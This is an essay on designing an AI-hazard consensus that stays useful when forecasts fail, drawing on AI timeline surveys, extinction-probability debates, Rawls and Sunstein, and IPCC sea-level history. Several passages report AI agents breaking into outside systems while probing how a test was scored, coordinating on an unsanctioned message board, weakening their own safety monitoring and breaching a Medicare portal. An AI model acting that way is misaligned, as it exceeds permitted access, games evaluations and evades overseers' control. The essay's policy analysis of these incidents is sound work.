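# Designing a consensus on future AI hazards that stays useful when predictions fail

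## How predictions about AI go wrong and why that matters for agreement

Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have been trying to agree on the dangers of AI systems that nobody has built yet. In November of that year, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. Such agreements have to come early because laws, tests and defences take years to set up. They therefore rest on predictions, and many predictions about AI have turned out wrong.

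A hazard is something that could cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is or who is exposed to it. Risk is the chance and severity of harm, and it depends on the hazard, who is exposed and how vulnerable they are. A wet floor is a hazard wherever it is, but the risk is small in a locked cellar and large in a hospital corridor. A consensus is an agreement clear enough for the parties to act on, even if they have different reasons for it or different beliefs about the future.

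A prediction contains a timing error if it names the right development but the wrong date, as when rain forecast for Tuesday comes on Thursday. It contains an error of kind if it gets the nature of the hazard wrong, such as its cause, its route or its victims. A town makes an error of kind if it builds a wall against the river and then floods from its own storm drains. The difference matters for anyone who prepared, because preparations can still help after a timing error, as an umbrella bought for Tuesday does on Thursday, but may not help after an error of kind, since the wall doesn't stop water from the drains.

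Both errors are hard to avoid under deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how things work, or on how to value outcomes. AI policy has all three disagreements. Some forecasters think that AI able to do AI research would improve itself very fast, while others expect the need for real-world data to hold it back. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that a shared forecast would not settle everything, because a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same numbers and still weigh security against innovation differently.

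### The record on dates

Most early AI forecasts set dates that were too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Both quotations appear in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, so it can't show how often forecasters fail. Forecasts from a survey of 352 AI researchers, taken about six years before ChatGPT, held up much better. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, reviewed the survey's 32 milestones and judged the experts' overall sense of the pace "just right".

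The best-known recent figures come from the same line of surveys. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The previous year's survey, conducted before ChatGPT came out, had put the date at 2060, 13 years later.

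The same survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why this date should fall 69 years after the 2047 date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues had told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues also report that changing how the interviewer frames the question, with the definition held fixed, can move the answer by ten to 15 years. Ministers who hope for either date can therefore cite the same survey in support.

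Individual forecasters also revise their predictions. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took the year as a firm prediction, but the authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were later. Definitions of AGI vary; the authors mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 in April 2025 and 2030 that November, and Lifland's as 2031 and then 2035.

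In April 2026, after coding agents had improved faster than they expected, both forecasters reversed direction and brought their AGI medians forward by about a year and a half, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A much bigger jump came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that at some point in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. The main reason for the jump was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, from which they inferred that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their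 own model forecasts had given that less than a 4% chance. Others changed their minds too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligence might come as soon as the following year.

The broadest recent scoring of AI forecasts is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also underestimated the pace, and gives a plausible reason. In early 2025 nobody knew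 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which turned out to be too slow because the new trend continued.

Most of this concerns test scores and revenue, which are easy to check. On jobs and economic output, most forecasters expected little visible effect by now and were right. Other people who have scored forecasts found a less one-sided record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate set of forecasts, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario. The figures below also draw on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and on AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous site that tracks only eleven high-profile public predictions.

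| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | The forecast was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% solved in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute; Todd |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | Median: 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Median: 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right | Epoch AI |
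| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
| *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions for 2025 | Full pace of the scenario | About 65% of that pace, later revised to 75% | Too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow | Todd |
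| AI writes 90% of code | By 2025 | Missed | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |

*AI 2027* appears twice, with errors in opposite directions. Planners can't correct forecasts by adding a fixed number of years, as they could if forecasters were always two years early. The people who revise their forecasts most carefully have moved their dates both earlier and later within twelve months.

Forecasters have not converged either. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports when three groups expect AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public. For AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the median was 2050 among experts and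 2047 among superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives this century. All three groups also expected AI to reach the same 80% success rate on tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI passed the three-hour mark in April, the month the survey opened.

### When harm takes another route

Far fewer people track errors in predictions about how AI might cause harm than errors in predictions of benchmark results, which are easier to check because each result is a dated number. Some mistaken predictions about harm have still been recorded.

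When OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, its staff had prepared for political disinformation in particular. In a 2022 account titled *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, they reported that the actual misuse was more varied and included things that had not featured prominently in their first assessments, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Disinformation was a real hazard, but it did not take up most of their time.

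Another case concerns the security of AI companies. *AI 2027* gave its fictional leading company a security level meant to stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. A follow-up that compared the story with reality in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was unsure where AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) belonged on the scale of security levels, but considered OpenAI and Anthropic not yet secure against them. Because the scale ranks human attackers, a company could move up it and still be open to intrusion by its own AI agents.

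The third case needs more caution. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating the chance of human extinction and trying to persuade one another. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades system operators to hand over control, or one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were, as far as METR could tell, mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. The break-in fell far short of extinction and hasn't proved the forecasters wrong about anything they were asked, but a defence built around persuasive machines would have focused on the wrong threat.

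### Predict, then act

People usually plan for danger by predicting what will probably happen and then choosing the best response, an approach decision analysts call "predict, then act". In its full form, the planner lists the possible futures, gives each a probability, works out how well each measure would do in each future, and picks the measure with the highest probability-weighted average result. This works very well for something like car insurance.

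Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if a certain disaster happened, and let *p* be the probability of that disaster. The planner buys the safeguard when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the planner buys the safeguard when the probability of disaster is above 1%.

In the tournament, the median AI expert put *p* for extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. With a threshold of 1%, the median expert would buy the safeguard and the median superforecaster would not. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.25% to 12%. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but reported that few changed their minds. If a government waits for its advisers to agree on *p*, it may never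 act, and the advisers will spend their time arguing about *p*. This deadlock can happen even when everyone would have accepted the safeguard for some other reason.

The other failure comes when the parties do agree, or one of them wins, but the forecast is wrong. A plan built on that forecast suits one future and does badly in the others. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), using Kokotajlo's probabilities from early that year. Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% at some later time. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would, by the same forecast, have a 65% chance of being wrong.

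Brittleness can also damage people's credibility. Ord worries that a named year will pass without incident and that the public will then dismiss everyone who mentioned it, including those who only called it possible. Plans can also be brittle because they rely on political predictions. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese state has merged its AI projects by mid-2026, but by August 2026 the scenario's authors saw no sign that this had happened. A diplomat who had prepared to negotiate with a single Chinese project would have had no counterpart.

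### Should governments use extinction probabilities at all?

Such numbers still appear in public debate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a 2026 essay for *Time*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they first argue that a legitimate state must give people reasons when it limits their freedom, and that a number alone is not a reason. They then examine the ways a forecaster could justify such a number.

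Insurers estimate risk from similar past cases, but human extinction by AI has none. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroid strikes without having seen one, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and governance. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and informed people's judgements differed widely in the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor compare an AI expert at the 75th percentile with a superforecaster at the 25th and find that their estimates differ by a factor of at least 100.

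One argument holds that a track record can't tell us whom to trust about rare dangers. Imagine one forecaster who always knows and reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every rare danger, sometimes enormously, yet their scores differ only on those rare events, and only slightly. If each forecasts a separate set of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with one standard scoring rule, and a trillion with another. The set-up somewhat inflates those figures, since scoring both forecasters on the same events removes most of the noise and reduces the number to roughly a hundred thousand. That is still far more forecasts than any real track record contains, so the conclusion holds.

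They also suspect that the estimates run high. People who think AI will change everything are more likely to go into AI research, and a forecaster who says "zero" and is wrong receives an unlimited penalty under the logarithmic rule, so an unsure one does better to lean upwards. This argument is less convincing than the rest, because they leave aside reasons for underestimation, saying that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. In Todd's scoring, most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, though forecasts of ability and forecasts of extinction could err in opposite directions.

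Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, where outcomes arrive often enough to show who forecasts well. They object to using extinction estimates to justify costly policies, especially restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

A reader objected to that last step in a comment under the essay, asking how the authors can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the danger. Likewise, a government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost has acted as if *p* were below *C*/*L*, even if nobody wrote down a number. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because the experts also find "no eruption" credible. Waiting for better evidence is also a policy, and possibly a bad one, since Ord expects the uncertainty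 about AI to last until there is time only for blunt responses.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who want restrictions, because restrictions take something away from people today. That is a respectable principle of government, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the disaster is. Their critics have no better estimate. The disagreement over *p* will probably continue, and neither side has a method that should persuade the other.

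They can ask for less. Narayanan and Kapoor end by recommending policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The commenter accepted this but wanted the policies to help if the risk is high, too. People who disagree about nearly everything else can work on those terms, as Narayanan and Kapoor did when they wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the *AI 2027* authors. Decision theorists have tools for choosing such policies, including regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done.

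Forecasts still help identify which futures a plan ought to survive. But a consensus is useful to the extent that acting on it helps even when its predictions fail, so the parties can judge a proposed agreement without first deciding whose forecast is right. They can suppose that the harm comes ten years earlier or later than expected, or by a route nobody listed, and ask what the agreed actions would still be good for.

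## Choosing what to agree on and recording what is disputed

A joint text on AI hazards usually mixes several kinds of statement, and wrong predictions damage some of them much more than others. A group worried about AI agents breaking into banks, for example, could agree on a forecast, a causal claim ("X leads to Y"), a conditional ("if X, then Y"), a measure that somebody has to carry out, or a research priority. The table gives an invented example of each.

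| Kind of statement | Example | After a timing error | After an error of kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | By 2030, an AI agent will be able to empty a bank's accounts without human help | False, and readers trust the rest of the text less | False, and people who relied on it prepared for the wrong thing |
| Causal claim | Agents that earn rewards for test scores learn to cheat on the test | Unaffected, because it contains no date | Possibly still true, but little help if the harm has another cause |
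| Conditional | If an agent can break into a bank unaided, its developer keeps it off the open internet | Still applies, whenever the condition comes true | Still in force, but the condition may never come true, so nobody acts |
| Measure | Banks keep copies of their records offline | Useful if the copies exist in time; buying early costs money | Useful if it also works against other causes, such as a fire or a faulty update |
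| Research priority | Find out how to detect an agent doing something nobody asked for | Too late if the hazard comes early | Useful if the question is broad enough to cover the real hazard |

Only the forecast can fail simply because a date passes. A measure isn't true or false, so a bad argument for it does no harm as long as there is also a good one. Drafters often lose this advantage by writing the reason into the measure, as in "Because AI agents will be able to empty accounts by 2030, banks should keep offline copies." If the forecast fails, a bank that dislikes the expense can use that as a reason not to keep copies, although they would still protect it in a fire. It is safer to state the measure on its own and let each party list its reasons elsewhere.

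AI companies have made many if-then commitments, in which they promise to adopt stated safeguards if a system reaches a stated capability. These commitments still apply if the capability arrives earlier or later than predicted. But if the parties choose the wrong condition, the harm can occur even though everyone keeps their promises. A consensus text therefore also needs some measures that apply whatever happens.

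Where a text does need forecasts, forecasts of AI capabilities seem safer than forecasts of social effects. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing the world of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects did not, overall, get even the direction right, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but they also say that AI companions and their harms surprised most observers.

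### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

When a consensus states measures separately from the reasons for them, people can agree on a measure while disagreeing about why it is needed. The philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* how a democracy can stay stable when its citizens hold contradictory religions and philosophies. Rawls thought that only an oppressive state could make them all accept one doctrine, but that they could reach the same principles of justice from different starting points. In his example, a religious believer supports basic freedoms because their faith calls for toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a general moral theory. A third person has no such theory but considers the political values important enough to support the same freedoms.

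Rawls contrasts this overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each party keeps only while it serves its interests, like a treaty between rival states. The test is whether each party would still keep to the terms if it became dominant. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was a modus vivendi, because both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy and either side would have dropped toleration once it had the power.

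In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues that judges can agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the principle behind it. When they disagree about a principle, they move to a more specific question. Committees that get stuck on a detail tend instead to retreat to a principle vague enough for everyone to sign. An AI committee that followed Sunstein would stop arguing about whether machines will become superintelligent and ask, for example, how many days a company should have to report a break-in by its own AI agents.

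Some scholars of AI policy have proposed agreements of this kind between people who worry about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, and people who worry about far more capable systems in the future. They propose them only when nobody can settle the underlying dispute soon and something urgent needs doing anyway. For example, both groups could support limits on technology that covertly steers what people see and believe. The first group objects to manipulation by today's companies, and the second fears that a future regime could use the technology to make its values permanent. The scholars also warn that if the parties agree only that developers should act responsibly, and not on which tests a product must pass, they stop arguing in the open and get no policy in return.

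Any agreement that starts with general aims faces that danger. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: a way of living with it that leaves humans meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable. They want these aims to lead to concrete strategies. Few people would reject either aim, so the hard bargaining would start with the strategies.

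Narayanan and Kapoor think that seeking a belief halfway between the camps works badly. Their own view and that of *AI 2027* are each coherent accounts of how technology affects society, but a mixture of the two can contradict itself. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", so a compromise forecast would suit neither future. They consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs.

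Parties that agree on a measure still need some agreement about evidence. If they share a principle but not the rules for judging facts, they can't tell whether anyone is following the principle, and Rawls calls such an agreement "worthless". A requirement that developers show their systems are safe has this problem until the parties decide what counts as evidence of safety.

### Whether such agreements survive rising costs

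Critics can object that an agreement without shared reasons is shallow. Everyone signs while complying is easy, but a party that later has to delay a product or give up a lead over a rival has no reason of its own to keep complying.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows that governments can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring the treaty about by agreeing on concrete policy goals, winning over officials and keeping in touch with Soviet colleagues. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build defences that it banned, as critics of agreements without shared reasons would have predicted. But the treaty had lasted thirty years, and the two governments, which disagreed about most other things, would have had no treaty if they had waited to agree on reasons.

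Shallow agreements can also deepen. Rawls thought that toleration began after the Reformation as a reluctant truce and became a conviction over generations. Most people's beliefs fit together loosely, so they can come to value an arrangement that works and later adjust any beliefs that conflict with it. The political scientist Jacqueline Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, questions Rawls's premise that self-interested reasoning alone can't lead people to restrain themselves and cooperate. If Basu is right, even a *modus vivendi* may be more stable than Rawls thought. But AI policymakers probably don't have generations to find out whether a shallow agreement will last or deepen.

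The objection matters most for measures that require restraint. A bank that keeps offline copies protects itself, and would still do so if every other signatory left. A company that withholds a profitable system gives up profit while its rivals gain, so it will probably need a law, an inspector or matching promises from them. Negotiators can adapt Rawls's test by asking each party whether it would still carry out the measure if it were a year ahead of everyone else, and whether it would do so if the other side's forecast came true. A party that answers no should write down the point at which it would leave, so the others can plan for it.

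### Opponents who agreed, one year later

The two most widely discussed accounts of AI's future in 2025 were *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which compares AI to electricity, and they differed radically. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until they were satisfied. It came out in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

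The essay makes eleven points. The signatories use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. A benchmark is a standard test for AI, and it "saturates" when AI systems match or beat human experts on it. Alignment means training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations.

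| | Point | Kind of statement | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Forecast | Wrong about how long AI can work alone; right so far about gradual economic effects |
| 2 | Strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology | Conditional | Condition not yet met |
| 3 | Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon | Forecast | On course |
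| 4 | AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Forecast | Wrong about scientific discovery; the rest is open |
| 5 | AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Forecast | Open |
| 6 | Alignment is unsolved | Claim about the present, with research priorities and measures | Still true |
| 7 | AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Measure | Stands, but costs more |
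| 8 | Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | Measure | Stands |
| 9 | Governments must build the capacity to follow the AI industry | Measure | Stands |
| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Causal claim, with measures | Stands in part |
| 11 | A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should look out for one | Conditional, with a measure | Stands |

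The clearest failure is in point 4. The signatories expected that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026, an unreleased Claude model found a way to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allowed, refuting a conjecture that much of theoretical computer science had relied on. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model found the core algorithm without human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof by OpenAI's AI that refutes the same conjecture.

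In November, a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). OpenAI then released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as Sophie Huiberts calls them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Also in November, AI helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

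A defender of point 4 could reply that people chose these problems and that "science" usually means more than mathematics. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them, whereas a drug needs years of trials. Insilico Medicine (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, announced a late-stage trial of a drug found with AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years. A narrower prediction about experimental science may therefore still come true, even though the essay's broader one failed more than two years before its date.

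Point 1 contains a related mistake. It describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that can't work on its own for long. That description doesn't fit a three-day search for a proof, or METR's finding that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side added that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrived, which so far fits the evidence better than the main text does.

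The signatories were right about benchmark scores but disagreed about what they meant. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a high score shows AI can do the corresponding job, while the other three thought the gap between scores and job performance was smaller. Each side can find support in the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so it fell short of a human professional on most projects. A year earlier, the best agent had scored 2.5%.

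Most of the recommendations held up well. The signatories had advised people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved in a misaligned way when they broke into real outside systems during tests. The case for reporting rules has also grown stronger. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government heard about it only in September. A government would want earlier notice of such a breach regardless of whether AGI was two or fifty years away.

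Point 11 has become more pressing. The 3-SAT algorithm and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof both came from Anthropic models that the public could not use, so outsiders did not know what the models could do until somebody published the results. Nothing suggests a secret intelligence explosion, but governments would have to look for one among models that companies have not released.

Point 10 relied, at least in part, on a failed prediction. The signatories expected AI to remain mostly a tool before strong AGI, and displaced workers to find other tasks. Under those assumptions, spreading AI widely poses little danger. If agents can act alone for days, much more depends on where people deploy them. The signatories also hoped that AI would help defenders against cyberattacks. AI does find flaws, but it can find them faster than they are fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many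 Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count of 217 AI-found flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers.

Point 7 does not depend on a forecast, but it has become harder to follow. Its examples of what AI should not control include data centres and technology companies. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Following point 7 strictly would slow a company down much more today than in 2025. The camps may also disagree about this point, because the *AI 2027* side had said that handing over important decisions might make sense once somebody had rigorously shown that the systems were safe.

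The failed forecast could have done harm even where no recommendation depended on it, by causing good measures to start too late. The essay sets no deadlines, so a minister who believed that little would change before 2029 might have planned to introduce audits in 2028, leaving people without that protection until then.

People with opposite views of AI agreed on the prediction that failed, and their agreement may have made it look safer than it was. The essay acknowledges that the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. But the phrase "we all expect" covers both Kokotajlo, whose median was 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who were much more confident, so someone who reads only that phrase will miss the difference.

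### How a consensus range left out the ice

Climate scientists had faced this problem earlier, with more at stake. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range covered the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and slow changes in the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. It left out the possibility that the ice sheets would slide into the sea ever faster, because the models of the time couldn't reproduce that. Yet in early 2002 a large section of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf had broken up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it had sped up.

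Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes and anchors policymakers on the numerical estimates, while more extreme possibilities are overlooked. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, but the summary for policymakers did not mention it, and the top of the projected range for sea-level rise was lower than in the previous report. Oppenheimer was himself a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*.

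The article also describes an older case, in a passage excerpted in Grist's *Climate change: the limits of consensus*. From 1974 onwards, scientists projected the loss of the ozone layer using models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had dismissed. In 1985 a report revealed large seasonal losses over Antarctica, and the neglected reactions turned out to explain them. Some scientists had worried about these reactions earlier, but the official assessments had played down the uncertainty. The projections identified the right hazard but were wrong about the kind of process that would produce it.

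*A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon and colleagues, 2008) called the article misleading, with some justification, because the 2007 report did contain warnings. Its *Summary for Policymakers* explained that if the ice flow increased in line with temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, and that larger values "cannot be excluded". A footnote added that the previous report would have given similar ranges if it had treated uncertainty in the same way, so the apparent gain in certainty came largely from a change in method.

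Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *Response* (2008), that readers notice numbers and often ignore the qualifications around them. People were quoting 59 centimetres as the maximum without a warning. This argument is more useful to anyone designing such a document because it concerns what readers do with the text. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) traced sea-level figures from research papers to the IPCC, then to regional assessments, and then to building codes and land-use plans. People simplify the figures at each step, so a warning that appears only in the surrounding prose easily gets lost. Oppenheimer co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first, but the mechanism is plausible.

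The warning could have gone into the chart. *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a graphic from the Norwegian environmental information centre GRID-Arendal, shows the model range as a dark bar and the possible extra rise from the ice sheets as a lighter extension.

The IPCC did something similar in its 2021 report. It projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. The bottom of that range is above the top of the 2007 range, although the two reports measure from different starting years. The panel added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100, and five metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets, and it drew this possibility as a dashed curve on the main sea-level chart. RealClimate (2021), a website run by climate scientists, listed the new high-end scenario among its top three impressions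 of the report.

Kopp and colleagues explain how the panel combined rival estimates of sea-level rise. Each method gives a probability distribution. The panel set the combined range to run from the lowest 17th percentile that any method gave to the highest 83rd percentile. Under every method, the true value then has at least a 66% chance of lying inside the range, and the wider the range, the more the methods' estimates differ. The panel did this first with methods in which it had medium confidence, then again with less trusted ones included, such as a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and a survey of expert judgement.

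### Publishing ranges, omissions and dissent

AI forecasters could combine their estimates in the same way. Suppose one team expects a certain capability between 2027 and 2032, with a central date of 2029, and another expects it between 2040 and 2060, with a central date of 2049. The average of the central dates is 2039, which is outside both teams' ranges. The combined range, 2027 to 2060, shows how much they disagree but hides the gap between 2032 and 2040, so the document should print each team's range beside it. If the experts think something could happen but can't give it a range, the document should list it in the same table with a low-confidence label rather than in a paragraph twenty pages later.

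A consensus should also list what its numbers leave out and why. According to Kopp and colleagues, the IPCC's first three reports left rapid ice-sheet changes out of their tables and treated them as improbable, when in fact nobody could assign them a well-founded probability. The glaciologist John Mercer had warned of disaster from West Antarctica in 1978, while admitting that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Without a stated reason, a reader can't tell whether the experts examined a hazard and found it unlikely, failed to agree about it, or never examined it. For AI, an entry might simply read, "We did not assess harm from many agents acting together, because we found no method we trusted."

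Disagreements are easier to record before the participants start writing a common text. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that smaller groups, perhaps competing teams, write short reports on particular dangers, and that full consensus reports appear no more than once a decade. AI moves too fast for a ten-year cycle, but the competing teams are worth copying, because teams that write down their conclusions separately can't soften them in advance to please each other.

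In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy and proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, provide one. The proposal is based on the IPCC, whose authors seek agreement through discussion, without voting. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they can publish alternative interpretations and dissenting comments.

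Dissenters should write their own entries, because opponents often misunderstand what they disagree about. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, took recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) to be a crux in the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, meaning a question whose answer would change at least one side's view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they reply that it isn't a crux for them, because they expect the main obstacles to lie outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them. If Alexander had written the official summary, it would have recorded the wrong question. A useful entry states which measure the dissenters would change and what observation would change their minds. One reader of the *Common Ground* essay asked both sides for such observations in the comments.

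People who want no rules at all can quote published dissent as proof that the experts don't know. Another reader thanked the essay's signatories for taking that argument away, which they did without hiding their disputes. A larger consensus can do the same if every dissenting entry states whether it concerns a forecast or a policy measure. For example, Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about whether AI will transform the world within ten years, but both want independent auditors to test AI systems. If the document prints these two facts together, an opponent of audits can't use the disagreement to argue against them.

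## Describing hazards so that the description survives a surprise

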